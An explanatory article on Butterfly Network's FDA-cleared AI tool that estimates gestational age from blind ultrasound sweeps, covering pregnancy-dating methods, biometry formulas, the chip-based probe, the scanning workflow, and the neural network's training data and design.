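# Butterfly Network's FDA-cleared AI tool for estimating gestational age by ultrasound

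## The announcement and how pregnancies are dated

The Butterfly Gestational Age Tool is software that estimates how far along a pregnancy is from short ultrasound videos, which a health worker records by moving a handheld probe over the abdomen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 27 March 2026. Its maker, Butterfly Network, a Massachusetts company that sells handheld ultrasound probes, announced the clearance on 30 March. According to Butterfly Network (2026), the tool gives an estimate in under two minutes for pregnancies between 16 and 37 weeks, and the user does not have to capture or interpret an image or measure any part of the fetus. The official indication in FDA (2026) excludes use of the output for prenatal management or delivery planning. This limit does not appear in the company's announcement or in Reuters' *AI ultrasound pregnancy tool gets US approval*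 (2026).

Gestational age is the age of a pregnancy in weeks and days. By convention, doctors count it from the first day of the last menstrual period (LMP), about two weeks before conception, so a woman who is eight weeks pregnant conceived about six weeks ago. The due date is day 280, or 40 weeks. The same convention applies to in vitro fertilisation, where the clinic knows the embryo's age. For an embryo transferred on its fifth day, the due date is 261 days after the transfer. Adding the embryo's 5 days and the 14 days before conception gives 280.

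Clinicians usually estimate the age of other pregnancies from the date the woman gives for her last period, a scan of the whole embryo or fetus in the first 14 weeks, a later scan of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone, or a tape measurement of her abdomen. The Butterfly tool's range starts at 16 weeks, when the early scan is no longer possible, so it has to match the later scan.

### Dating without ultrasound

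Counting from the LMP is free and needs no equipment, but the count is correct only if the woman remembers the date and ovulated on day 14, as in a textbook 28-day cycle. About half of women recall the date accurately, according to the standard US guidance, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' *Methods for Estimating the Due Date* (2017).

The LMP can mislead even when a woman remembers it exactly. If she has a 35-day cycle and ovulates on day 21, she conceives a week later than the convention assumes, so at 20 weeks by the LMP her fetus is only as developed as an ordinary fetus at 19. A doctor who asks about cycle length can correct for this, and CRICO's *Pregnancy Dating/Estimated Date of Delivery (EDD)*, a guideline from the malpractice insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, calls for that correction. Irregular cycles are harder to correct for. *Ultrasound-based gestational-age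 estimation in late pregnancy* (Papageorghiou, Kemp and colleagues, 2016) adds oral contraceptives, a recent pregnancy and breastfeeding to the things that make the LMP unreliable.

These errors are common. In one randomised trial cited by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, 40% of the women who had a first-trimester scan had their due date changed because the dates based on the scan and on their last menstrual period differed by more than 5 days.

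The tape measure gives fundal height, the distance in centimetres from the pubic bone to the top of the uterus. In the second half of pregnancy, the height in centimetres roughly matches the number of weeks, so 28 cm suggests about 28 weeks. But the tape measures the uterus with everything in it, so twins, extra amniotic fluid or an unusually large or small fetus will distort the estimate. CRICO still lists uterine size at the first examination among its dating criteria, but gives no figure for its accuracy. The user of the Butterfly tool first enters the fundal height, which determines how many videos the software requires.

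### Dating by ultrasound

Before 14 weeks, the sonographer (a technician trained to take ultrasound images) measures crown-rump length, the straight-line distance from the top of the fetus's head to its bottom. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists rates this as the most accurate dating method, with an error of no more than 5 to 7 days, and less in earlier scans. It recommends averaging three measurements. The method stops working at a length of about 84 mm (14 weeks) because the growing fetus curls up and no longer lies in a straight line.

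After that, dating depends on fetal biometry. The sonographer measures some or all of four things: the width of the head (biparietal diameter, BPD), the distance around the head (head circumference, HC), the distance around the abdomen (abdominal circumference, AC) and the length of the thigh bone (femur length, FL). A published formula then converts the measurements into an age. A widely used one comes from Hadlock, Deter and colleagues (1984), in *Estimating Fetal Age*, who measured 361 fetuses once each, all from middle-class white women in Houston who were certain of their dates. With lengths in centimetres and age in weeks, their four-measurement formula is:

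GA = 10.85 + 0.060 × HC × FL + 0.670 × BPD + 0.168 × AC

In their tables, the average fetus at 24 weeks has a BPD of 5.9 cm, an HC of 22.4 cm, an AC of 19.7 cm and an FL of 4.4 cm. The formula gives 24.0 weeks for these measurements.

The more recent formula of Papageorghiou and colleagues comes from INTERGROWTH-21st, a study of healthy pregnancies in eight countries. They used one scan from each of 4,229 women and had a search program try more than 64,000 candidate equations. Only the head circumference and the femur length earned a place in the best one; adding the abdomen or the width of the head did not improve the prediction. (Hadlock's group had found much the same in 1984: head circumference and femur length together did about as well as all four measurements.) With lengths in millimetres, age in days and "ln" for the natural logarithm, the formula is:

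ln(GA) = 0.03243 × (ln HC)² + 0.001644 × FL × ln HC + 3.813

Take a fetus with a head circumference of 250 mm and a femur of 55 mm, the example that Papageorghiou and colleagues use.

- The logarithm of 250 is 5.5215, and its square is 30.487. The first term is therefore 0.03243 × 30.487 = 0.9887.
- The second term is 0.001644 × 55 × 5.5215 = 0.4993.
- With the constant, the sum is 5.3009. Undoing the logarithm gives 200.5 days, or about 28 weeks 4 days.

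The study also gives a formula for the spread, which puts the standard deviation at 6.9 days at this age. The 95% range around the estimate is therefore about 187 to 214 days, a span of nearly four weeks.

The choice of formula can change the estimate by more than a week. If the sonographer could measure only the head, the INTERGROWTH-21st equation for head circumference would give 189.8 days, almost 11 days less for the same fetus. Hadlock's equation for head and femur gives 27.4 weeks, about 9 days less. This fetus is a hard case because its thigh bone is long for its head, but even for the average 24-week fetus in Hadlock's table, the INTERGROWTH-21st formula gives 24 weeks 5 days. So the result of a study comparing software with "biometry" depends partly on which formula the researchers chose.

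Biometry also takes skill. To measure the head, the sonographer has to find a specific slice through the brain, at the level of the thalami, with a small landmark called the cavum septi pellucidi in view. The abdomen must appear as circular as possible, with the stomach and umbilical vein visible, and pressing too hard with the probe distorts it. The femur must lie almost flat across the screen with both ends showing. INTERGROWTH-21st had 39 sonographers, all rigorously trained to a common standard, who took each measurement three times from three separate images. Few clinics without a sonographer could attempt this. Jeffrey Stringer, who led the work behind the Butterfly model at the University of North Carolina, said in a university statement that the aim was "to decouple image acquisition from interpretation".

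### Why later scans are less accurate

Biometry measures fetal size, and the formula uses it to estimate age. The estimate is most accurate while normal fetuses of the same age are nearly the same size, and becomes less accurate as their sizes diverge and growth slows.

The same difference in head size causes a larger dating error later in pregnancy, because the head grows more slowly. Hadlock and colleagues put the standard deviation of head circumference at about 1 cm. A healthy fetus whose head is 1 cm larger than average will look older than it is, even if the scan is accurate. By their averages, a head at 16 weeks is 12.4 cm around and grows by about 1.4 cm a week, so this fetus looks 5 days too old. At 36 weeks, the average is 32.8 cm and growth has slowed to about half a centimetre a week, so the fetus looks two weeks too old.

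Measurement error adds to this because the absolute error of each measurement also grows with the fetus. For the INTERGROWTH-21st formula, the 95% range is about 5 days either way at 14 weeks, 9 days at 20 weeks, 13 days at 28 weeks and more than 16 days at 34 weeks. The Hadlock formula's range is similar, at about 10 days either way between 18 and 24 weeks and 17 days between 30 and 36 weeks.

Disease is a separate problem because it pushes the errors in one direction. A fetus that is growing poorly is small for its age, so a formula based on size will underestimate its age. The same formula will overestimate the age of a very large fetus, as in some pregnancies with diabetes. If the doctor then moves the due date to fit the scan, a growth-restricted fetus is recorded as a younger fetus of normal size. Papageorghiou and colleagues regard this as a limit on every dating method that relies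 on fetal size, and note that abnormal growth is more common in the populations most likely to need late dating. A better formula would not remove this limit. A neural network that sees the whole video might pick up signs of maturity other than size, or it might only be measuring size in another way, so the studies need to test whether it can overcome the problem.

### When doctors change a due date

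Doctors can usually date a pregnancy from both the last menstrual period (LMP) and a scan, and the two dates rarely agree exactly. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists sets a threshold for the difference at each stage of pregnancy. If the difference is larger than the threshold, doctors use the scan date; otherwise, they normally keep the LMP date. The College reaffirmed this guidance in 2025.

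| Age by LMP at the scan | What the sonographer measures | Stated accuracy of the scan | Change the due date if the scan differs by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks 6 days | Crown-rump length | ±5–7 days | 5 days |
| 9 weeks to 13 weeks 6 days | Crown-rump length | ±5–7 days | 7 days |
| 14 weeks to 15 weeks 6 days | Biometry | ±7–10 days | 7 days |
| 16 weeks to 21 weeks 6 days | Biometry | ±7–10 days | 10 days |
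| 22 weeks to 27 weeks 6 days | Biometry | ±10–14 days | 14 days |
| 28 weeks or later | Biometry | ±21–30 days | 21 days |

The College says expert reviewers chose the cutoffs because no study establishes a single correct point. The cutoffs increase during pregnancy because later scans are less accurate, so a late scan has to disagree with the LMP by a lot before it is more likely to be right. For the woman with the 35-day cycle, whose LMP date is wrong by exactly 7 days, even a perfect scan would cross the threshold only before 9 weeks. After that, her doctor would keep the wrong date unless they asked about her cycle or used the discretion that the College allows for smaller differences when the LMP is doubtful.

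Two other rules apply to any tool that works from 16 weeks. A second-trimester scan should almost never change a date that a first-trimester scan has confirmed. The College also classes a pregnancy as "suboptimally dated" if no scan before 22 weeks has confirmed or revised the date, however good a later scan is. About two-thirds of the Butterfly tool's range falls after 22 weeks.

### What depends on the date

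Obstetricians use gestational age to schedule and interpret prenatal tests and to judge whether a fetus is growing normally. They also use it to determine whether labour is preterm, and so whether to give the mother steroids that mature the baby's lungs or to arrange more specialised newborn care. Near the end of pregnancy, they use it to decide when to consider inducing labour.

Papageorghiou and colleagues give an example of how a late estimate complicates such a decision. A woman arrives in threatened preterm labour, and a scan puts her at 34 weeks 6 days. The true age could be as low as 32 weeks 6 days or, if the fetus is growth-restricted, as high as 36 weeks 5 days. They advise planning around the lower limit when the danger is preterm birth. If the danger is a prolonged pregnancy, they suggest considering induction at 40 weeks, since the pregnancy may be further along than estimated.

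When a pregnancy's dating is uncertain, *Assigning EDC*, guidance from the South Carolina hospital system Prisma Health, suggests a second scan three to four weeks after the first to check growth, and closer monitoring of the fetus from 39 to 40 weeks. It calls for delivery at 41 weeks by the best available estimate.

The simplest remedy is an earlier scan. Since 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended one ultrasound scan before 24 weeks for all pregnant women. WHO (2022) kept the recommendation after reviewing the evidence again, and WHO (2025) repeats it, rating the certainty of the evidence as low. Accurate dating does not by itself establish how much outcomes improve for mothers and babies. WHO (2018) does not recommend a routine scan after 24 weeks for women who have had the early one.

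Age is only one reason for the scan. WHO also lists checking whether the pregnancy is in the uterus, whether the heart is beating, and the size and number of fetuses, and it wants the person scanning to have specialised training. A tool that outputs only an age would do part of that job, but even that part is often not done. Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, call the WHO recommendation "aspirational" in many low- and middle-income countries, which lack both machines and people trained to use them. Many women there also make their first antenatal visit late, when biometry is least accurate.

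### How studies score an estimate

Researchers measure a dating method's accuracy against a gestational age they treat as true, called the reference date. They subtract it from each estimate, so a positive error means the method made the pregnancy look too old. If a method dates three pregnancies with errors of +2, −4 and +6 days, it overestimated the first and third ages and underestimated the second.

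- The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs: (2 + 4 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4 days. It is the typical size of a miss.
- The bias keeps the signs: (2 − 4 + 6) ÷ 3 = +1.3 days. On average the method runs slightly high.
- The limits of agreement are the range expected to hold about 95% of the errors, namely the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 5.0 days, so the limits run from about −8.5 to +11.2 days.

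A method can look good on one measure and bad on another. Errors of +10 and −10 days average to a bias of zero, but either would be alarming in a clinic. An error of +4 days in every patient gives the same MAE as the toy example, but subtracting four days from each estimate would remove it. For a doctor assessing one patient, the limits of agreement are usually the most informative of the three measures because they show how wrong a single estimate could plausibly be.

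The 95% ranges also look much worse than an MAE, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. If the errors follow a bell curve with no bias, the 95% range extends about two and a half times the MAE in each direction. Benson and colleagues give 3.9 days as the expected MAE for ordinary biometry between 18 and 24 weeks. That corresponds to a range of about 10 days either way, which is what Hadlock's group reported for the same weeks. "Accurate to within 4 days on average" and "accurate to within 10 days" can therefore describe the same method. The expected MAE for biometry rises to 5.0 days between 24 and 30 weeks and 6.8 days between 30 and 36 weeks, so a study's overall MAE depends heavily on how many of the women were late in pregnancy.

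All of these scores are only as reliable as the reference date. Benson and colleagues took their reference date from an early crown-rump measurement and counted forward. INTERGROWTH-21st accepted an LMP only if the woman was certain of it, had regular cycles and had an early scan that agreed to within 7 days. A study that uses the reported LMP as its reference without such checks includes LMP errors in its results. A correct estimate for the woman with the 35-day cycle would then count as 7 days too low, whether it came from a sonographer or software.

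## How the scan is done

A user of the Butterfly tool moves the probe along set paths over the abdomen instead of looking for the exact slices that biometry requires. Researchers call each resulting video a blind sweep because the user does not look at the ultrasound image while recording it.

The scan uses a handheld probe, a phone or tablet, and Butterfly's app. The newer of the two compatible probes, the iQ3, is 15 cm long and weighs 300 g, according to Butterfly Network's *Butterfly iQ3 Personal Ultrasound System User Manual* (2026). It has a built-in battery and connects to the tablet by cable.

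### The probe

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound too high-pitched to hear into the body and picks up the echoes from the boundaries between tissues. The machine calculates the depth of each boundary from the time its echo takes to return. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so an echo from 10 cm down returns after about 130 millionths of a second. The machine displays stronger echoes as brighter points, which together form a grey image.

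Most probes make the sound with piezoelectric crystals, which change shape under a voltage and produce a voltage when an echo squeezes them. *Ultrasound-on-chip platform for medical imaging, analysis, and collective intelligence* (Rothberg, Ralston and colleagues, 2021) explains why these probes are expensive. The manufacturer cuts one piece of crystal into separate elements and connects a shielded cable to each, partly by hand. The cables take up space and add weight, so a probe often has only about 128 elements. Each crystal also covers a limited range of frequencies. High frequencies show finer detail but fade quickly in tissue, while low frequencies reach deeper, so scanning the whole body generally takes at least three kinds of probe.

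Butterfly replaced the crystals with a silicon chip. The chip's surface has a grid of 140 by 64 elements, 8,960 in all, spaced about a fifth of a millimetre apart. Each element works like a drum, with a silicon membrane 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick over a much thinner sealed gap and an electrode underneath. Engineers call these elements capacitive micromachined ultrasonic transducers (CMUTs).

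- To send sound, the chip keeps the membrane at a fixed voltage and swings the voltage of the electrode by up to 25 volts either way. The electrical attraction between them rises and falls, and the membrane vibrates.
- To receive sound, the chip works in reverse. An echo moves the membrane and changes the width of the gap, which produces a small electrical signal. Circuits directly beneath the membrane amplify it and convert it to digital data.

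The chip can also delay each element's pulse in steps of 6.25 billionths of a second, so that the waves reinforce one another at a chosen depth. A conventional probe focuses the waves partly with a lens of fixed shape. Because the membranes work over a wide range of frequencies (1 to 12 MHz in the iQ3), one probe can replace three.

Chip-based probes are cheaper because a semiconductor factory can make the elements and their electronics in bulk, without cutting crystal or attaching cables to each element. Butterfly launched its first chip-based probe, the iQ, in 2018, then the iQ+ in 2020 and the iQ3 in 2024, according to *Advances and Challenges of Capacitive Micromachined Ultrasonic Transducers in Medical Imaging*. The technology is still uncommon. *Systematic Review of Commercially Available Clinical CMUT-Based Systems* lists four clinically approved devices, all from Butterfly and Hitachi.

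The chip's effect on image quality is less clear. Rothberg and colleagues, who all worked for Butterfly, acknowledge that earlier silicon transducers often lacked the sensitivity and sound pressure for general clinical use. *Imaging performance of portable and conventional ultrasound imaging technologies for ophthalmic applications* compared the original iQ with a conventional eye scanner. Both devices showed details of 0.1 mm in test objects made of polymer and gelatin. Two of three retina specialists had no preference between the images, while the third preferred the conventional scanner for resolution, detail and diagnostic confidence. The specialists could tell which device had produced each image, which may have influenced them. An eye is also much shallower than a pregnant uterus, so this comparison is weak evidence about fetal images. For dating, image quality matters less than whether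 the model can estimate gestational age correctly from this probe's videos, which the University of North Carolina (UNC) tested directly.

The chip and battery warm the probe, and the system stops scanning when the surface that touches the patient reaches 43°C. In a room at about 25°C, that takes 10 to 25 minutes of uninterrupted scanning at high power, far longer than one examination. The limit could matter in a hot clinic with a queue of patients.

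### Fundal height

The user plugs in the probe, logs in to the app and selects one of its two obstetric presets, which are saved groups of imaging settings. The gestational age tool is in the menu of both presets.

The user first measures the fundal height without ultrasound, following directions on the screen, and selects the result in centimetres. The FDA says this number determines how many sweeps the user must record, presumably because a larger uterus takes more sweeps to cover.

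In the version that UNC tested in a 2024 trial, fundal height also determined the probe's depth and gain settings (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024, *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*). Depth is how far into the body the image extends, and gain is how much the system amplifies the echoes. The image cuts off the far side of the fetus if the depth is too shallow, and the fetus appears smaller if it is too deep.

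In UNC's earlier research in Zambia, midwives set the scan depth by hand. They used 11 cm if they could not feel the top of the uterus, 13 cm if they could feel it but the fundal height was under 25 cm, and 15 cm if the fundal height was 25 cm or more.

According to the FDA's description, the model uses only the sweeps to estimate gestational age and does not take the tape measurement of fundal height as an input. A wrong measurement could still affect the estimate indirectly, by leading the user to record too few sweeps.

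The fundal height measurement also gives a rough check on whether the tool is suitable. Butterfly Network warns that the pregnancy may be outside the tool's range if the user cannot feel the uterus or the fundal height is more than 37 cm.

### Recording the sweeps

During the sweeps, the woman can lie in any comfortable position where the user can reach the front and sides of her abdomen. The user applies gel because air between the probe and the skin would reflect most of the sound.

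The first sweep starts with the probe on the pubic bone and its orientation mark facing the woman's right. The user taps "Start Recording" and has 10 seconds to follow the path in an animation, which replaces the live ultrasound image. The user then taps "Redo" to repeat the sweep or "Continue" to move to the next one.

The marketed tool uses vertical and horizontal sweeps, as did the UNC research. In that research, vertical sweeps went from the pubic bone to the top of the uterus (the fundus). For horizontal sweeps, the user turned the probe so that its mark faced the woman's head and moved it from one side of the uterus to the other. The first pass was just above the pubic bone, and later passes were higher up. Novices recorded three sweeps in each direction.

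The required speed depends on the woman's size. With a fundal height of 28 cm, a vertical sweep has to cover nearly 3 cm a second to reach the top of the uterus in time. At 16 cm, about half that speed is enough. The neural network uses the whole recording, so the user does not have to stop at the fetal head or femur.

### Catching a bad sweep

A user who cannot see the image may not notice that the probe has lost contact with the skin. For the 2024 trial, Stringer and colleagues therefore added a check that made the user repeat any sweep below a set quality threshold. Butterfly's instructions for the marketed version mention no such check, and the user decides when to use "Redo". If the tool cannot calculate an age, it shows an error message at the end, and the user should rescan the woman. If three rescans also fail, Butterfly advises measuring the fetus manually or using another dating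 method.

In *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis*, Bhandari, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested how much bad sweeps can affect results. Using recordings from Chapel Hill and Lusaka, where UNC collected its data, they trained models to determine whether the fetus was head-down and whether the placenta was at the front or back of the uterus. They then altered half of the test sweeps by reversing them, mirroring them as if the user had held the probe the wrong way round, cutting them short, or combining these errors.

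Separate software checked for the errors. It was more than 99% accurate in determining whether a sweep was mirrored, 97% accurate for reversal, and 89% accurate for incompleteness. The researchers replaced the flagged sweeps and ran the models again.

| Task, from a single sweep | Accuracy with the altered sweeps | Accuracy after replacing flagged sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fetus head-down? | 66% | 84% |
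| Is the placenta at the front or back? | 78% | 89% |

Dating may be less sensitive to some of these errors. Mirroring a video changes which way the fetus seems to lie, but not the size of its head. An incomplete sweep is more worrying because it could miss the head altogether, and the software was worst at detecting this error. The improvement in practice would probably be smaller than the table shows, because Bhandari and colleagues replaced each flagged sweep with the undamaged original, while a real user might repeat the mistake.

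### Getting and saving the result

After the last sweep, the user taps "Calculate". In earlier research on blind sweeps, a central server processed the videos. Stringer and colleagues adapted their model to run inside the Butterfly app on an Android tablet, so it could estimate gestational age without a network connection.

The marketed system still needs the internet occasionally. The user has to be online to log in and to upload results, and the app disables the probe if it hasn't connected for 30 days. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in six Zambian antenatal clinics that supplied mobile data along with the probes.

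The screen shows the estimated age with a margin of error. The margin is the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' general figure for ultrasound at that stage of pregnancy, so it does not change with the quality of the scan.

The user can then delete the result, or tap "Finalize" to add patient details and notes, review the videos and save everything as a study. Uploading the study to Butterfly's cloud service lets other clinicians open it. After the upload, the app deletes its copy from the tablet.

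### How long it takes

The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the marketed tool uses six sweeps, the same number that novices recorded in the UNC research. Neither the FDA nor Butterfly's manual gives a fixed number. The number depends on fundal height, so six is probably typical but may not apply to every woman.

Recording six 10-second sweeps takes one minute. Butterfly's announcement on Business Wire says that entering the fundal height, applying gel and performing the sweeps takes under two minutes in total. That leaves less than a minute for everything else, which is plausible for a practised user if no sweep needs repeating. Measuring the fundal height may take extra time, since the company mentions only entering it. If the tool fails and the user rescans the woman three times, recording alone takes four minutes.

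Cleaning the probe takes longer than recording the sweeps. After each patient, the user should wipe the probe for at least a minute and then disinfect it, keeping the surface wet for two minutes with the recommended wipes or ten minutes with bleach. If the scan takes two minutes, a clinic with one probe should therefore allow at least five minutes per patient.

### What the user must already know

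Before starting, the user needs to know that there is only one fetus, in the uterus, and to have reason to think the pregnancy is between 16 and 37 weeks. The last menstrual period or the fundal height can suggest the gestational age, but neither can rule out twins. A woman carrying twins at 24 weeks might have the fundal height expected for one fetus at 28 weeks, which is well within the tool's range.

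Butterfly also advises against using the tool if the woman has a body mass index over 40 or a condition that may affect fetal growth, such as diabetes or hypertension, or if the fetus has a known major malformation. The estimate may be inaccurate in these cases. Women who have had no earlier scan most need an estimate of gestational age, but nobody has checked them for twins or fetal malformations.

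The tool's only finding is an age. Several things that an ordinary obstetric scan can show are missing:

- **Heartbeat.** An age on the screen does not establish that the fetus is alive.
- **Number of fetuses.** The tool does not report twins.
- **Position of the placenta.** A placenta that covers the cervix can cause dangerous bleeding.
- **Position of the fetus.** The tool does not report whether the fetus is head-down or breech.
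- **Malformations.** The tool does not examine the fetus's organs or limbs.

Some of this information is in the videos. Bhandari and colleagues' models used similar sweeps to find the position of the fetus and placenta. The Google system in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* estimates age and fetal position from six sweeps. The Butterfly tool does not identify the position of the fetus or placenta.

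The user can look for a heartbeat with the same probe in its ordinary imaging mode, but this requires reading a live image. In the Zambian programme, nurses, midwives and clinical officers learned to do this as well as to record the blind sweeps, so they needed some training in reading ultrasound, which the dating tool itself does not require.

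## How the model turns sweeps into an age

The Butterfly tool's model is a neural network, a program with millions of numbers that a computer adjusts on examples until the outputs come close to the known answers. The input is a set of ultrasound sweeps, and the output is a gestational age in days. Nobody programmed the network to find a head or a femur, and its output does not show which fetal features it used. What it learned depends on the pregnancies in the training data and the ages UNC assigned to them.

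### The training data

The data come from the Fetal Age Machine Learning Initiative (FAMLI), which UNC runs in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and Lusaka, Zambia. Between September 2018 and June 2021, it enrolled 4,695 women, each carrying one fetus. At each visit, a certified sonographer took standard measurements of the fetus and recorded blind sweeps on both a commercial machine and the original Butterfly iQ. From June 2020, nurse-midwives with no ultrasound training also recorded sweeps in Zambia.

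UNC set aside 1,008 women for testing and excluded others who lacked a reliable date or usable videos, which left 3,509. The researchers randomly picked four-fifths of these women to train the network and used the rest to tune the settings that training does not adjust.

| Training and tuning data | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3,509 | |
| Scans | 5,958 | 1.7 per woman |
| Sweeps | 109,806 | 18 per scan |
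| Video frames | 21,264,762 | 194 per sweep |

The "21 million images" in publicity for the tool are these video frames. A 10-second sweep with 194 frames has one about every twentieth of a second. If the probe moves at 3 cm a second, it travels about 1.5 mm between frames, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The average woman contributed about 6,000 frames, but they show only one fetus, at one or two ages.

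The extra frames show the fetus from many awkward angles, which helps the network handle poor views. They add little information about how much healthy fetuses of the same age differ, because that depends on the number of pregnancies sampled, which is about 3,500. The model of Benson and colleagues used a tenth as many images, just over two million, but they came from 78,531 pregnancies, 22 times as many.

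*Adaptive Frame Selection for Gestational Age Estimation from Blind Sweep Fetal Ultrasound* suggests how the same design performs with much less data. In it, Akumu, Elbatel and colleagues rebuilt UNC's network and trained it on part of a set of 162 scans from Spain and Kenya. The rebuilt network's MAE was 12.9 days, compared with 3.9 days for UNC's own version in its main test. The probes and women also differed, so the smaller data set probably explains only part of the gap.

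### How UNC dated the pregnancies

Each training scan needs a reference gestational age for the network to learn from. UNC used a different method in each country to set this age. *Deep learning to estimate gestational age from fly-to cineloop videos* (Viswanathan, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) lists the formulas.

- In North Carolina, women usually had an early scan. UNC followed the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' rule for choosing between the LMP date and the scan date, and used Hadlock's formula for the scan.
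- In Zambia, UNC considered the reported LMP too unreliable and took the date from the woman's first scan alone, using the INTERGROWTH-21st formula. Women in Lusaka typically start antenatal care at about 23 weeks, so this was often a late scan.

Both methods put errors into the training data. If the woman with the 35-day cycle had her first scan at 10 weeks, UNC would have kept her LMP date under the College's rule and labelled all her scans 7 days too old. In Lusaka, a fetus that measured 8 days small at its first scan would have been labelled 8 days too young for the rest of the pregnancy.

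For some women, the FAMLI scan was also the first dating scan, so its biometry supplied the "true" gestational age. UNC therefore could not use their scans to test the model against biometry, but it kept them in the training data. In such Zambian cases, the network was trained to reproduce a sonographer's measurement of fetal size from the same day.

Random errors in the labels mostly cancel out over thousands of women, but the network will learn a consistent error. The INTERGROWTH-21st formula can give an older age than Hadlock's for the same fetus, so if it overestimates age in Lusaka, the labels there will be too high. A test that uses the same labels cannot detect this, but the 2024 trial by Stringer and colleagues could, because they dated every pregnancy in both countries from a first-trimester crown-rump length.

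### From video frames to one number

UNC's network has two public rebuilds. Akumu and colleagues built one as a baseline for their own method. The other is in Global Health Labs' *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025), which describes models developed with the Gates Foundation and trained on FAMLI data. Both rebuilds have the same main steps, though some details may differ from the original.

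Akumu and colleagues take 16 frames at random from each sweep and resize them to 224 by 224 pixels. During training, they also rotate, crop and blur the frames and alter their brightness, so that the network does not depend on accidental details. Scale needs more care, because the same head covers fewer pixels in a deeper image. UNC excluded scans whose files did not record how many millimetres each pixel covers, presumably because it used that figure to put all the frames on the same scale.

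**Extracting features.** Each frame goes separately through a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger shapes. Akumu and colleagues use ResNet-50, a standard network that starts with settings learned from ordinary photographs. It turns frame *t* into a list of 2,048 numbers, x_t, called the frame's features.

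**Weighting the frames.** Many frames show only fluid, placenta or a blurred limb, so the network gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1 and then divides by the total:

w_t = sigmoid(V · tanh(W · x_t))

s_t = w_t ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

V and W are tables of numbers that the computer adjusts during training, N is the number of frames, and tanh and sigmoid are curves that keep values within fixed limits. s_t is the frame's share of the total. Engineers call this step attention.

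**Estimating the age.** The network shortens each feature list with another learned table, Q, adds the lists up in proportion to their shares, and applies a linear formula:

a = s₁ · Qx₁ + s₂ · Qx₂ + … + s_N · Qx_N

age in days = P · a + b

Because the last formula is linear and the shares add up to 1, the result is the same as estimating an age from every frame and taking a weighted average. For example, if three frames on their own would give 170, 205 and 198 days, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their shares are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the estimate is 198.5 days, or about 28 weeks 2 days. The poor frame that gave 170 days has little effect on the estimate.

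During training, Akumu and colleagues score the network by its mean absolute error (MAE). After each small batch of examples, the computer shifts every number in V, W, Q, P and the convolutional network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A 20-day miss counts twice as much as a 10-day miss. If the score squared the errors, it would count four times as much, and a few badly mislabelled pregnancies could distort the result.

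Global Health Labs notes that shuffling the frames doesn't change the estimate, so a user who records a sweep backwards should get the same age. The network also cannot measure how far the probe moved between two frames, so any information about size has to come from within single frames.

The attention step may matter less than its place in the design suggests. In Akumu and colleagues' small test, it reduced the MAE only from 13.2 to 12.9 days, with an uncertainty of about 2 days on each figure. Choosing better frames helped more, and the MAE fell to 9.6 days when they used separate software to remove frames without fetal anatomy and then near-duplicates. Picking frames at random is less of a problem with 109,806 sweeps, because a long training run will include most of the useful views.

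A full examination has several sweeps, and the software must combine them. It could pool all the frames, or estimate an age from each sweep and then average the ages. Neither the FDA's summary nor Stringer and colleagues' article explains which method the Butterfly version uses.

### Running the model on a tablet

Six sweeps contain roughly 1,160 frames. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per frame, or nearly 5 trillion in total. A server can do this quickly, but a cheap tablet may be slow, so Stringer and colleagues modified the model for the tablet version in their 2024 trial. Butterfly's engineers helped them build an encrypted copy into the company's software.

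Developers usually speed up such a model by replacing the convolutional network with a smaller one or processing fewer frames. Global Health Labs tried MobileNet V2, a small network designed for phones that needs less than a tenth of ResNet-50's multiplications. It was no less accurate than a larger alternative, with an MAE of 3.88 days against 3.94 days. The Google system in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* finished within 3 seconds of the end of a sweep on Android phones. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

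Much less is public about the version Butterfly sells. UNC says it licensed the technology to Butterfly and names Stringer, Ben Pokaprakarn and Juan Prieto as the inventors. The FDA summary calls the tool a deep-learning model and describes the FAMLI data in general terms, as "over 100,000" videos from "thousands of patients". It does not give the type of convolutional network, the number of frames per sweep or the model's settings.

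The summary also does not make clear whether anyone retrained the model after the 2024 trial. UNC had more data by then. Global Health Labs counts 6,205 women in the FAMLI recordings from 2018 to 2022, and another 1,233 in those from 2023 to 2025. Retraining could matter for the iQ3, a newer probe that the tool also works with. Its chip differs from that of the first iQ, which was used for the Butterfly sweeps in FAMLI's original data. Global Health Labs advises manufacturers to adjust its models with recordings from their own devices.

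The choice of probe may affect the result. In the study Butterfly submitted to the FDA, users scanned nearly all the women with both probes, and the iQ3's estimates averaged 2 to 4 days lower than the iQ+'s, depending on the stage of pregnancy.

### Why estimates run low near term

In UNC's early tests, the model tended to underestimate age after 37 weeks in sweeps recorded by novices. The model had few training scans from those weeks. In the 2024 trial, its mean absolute error was 6.1 days at 28–36 weeks and 11.5 days at 37–40 weeks, when it was less accurate than biometry. Stringer and colleagues advise against using the model at term.

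A shortage of late scans would produce this kind of error even if every label were correct. Late in pregnancy, a fetus that looks 39 weeks old could be a large one at 38 weeks or a small one at 40. If the training data contain more scans at 38 weeks than at 40, 38 weeks is the more likely age, and a network trained to minimise its average error will learn to shift its estimates towards the younger age.

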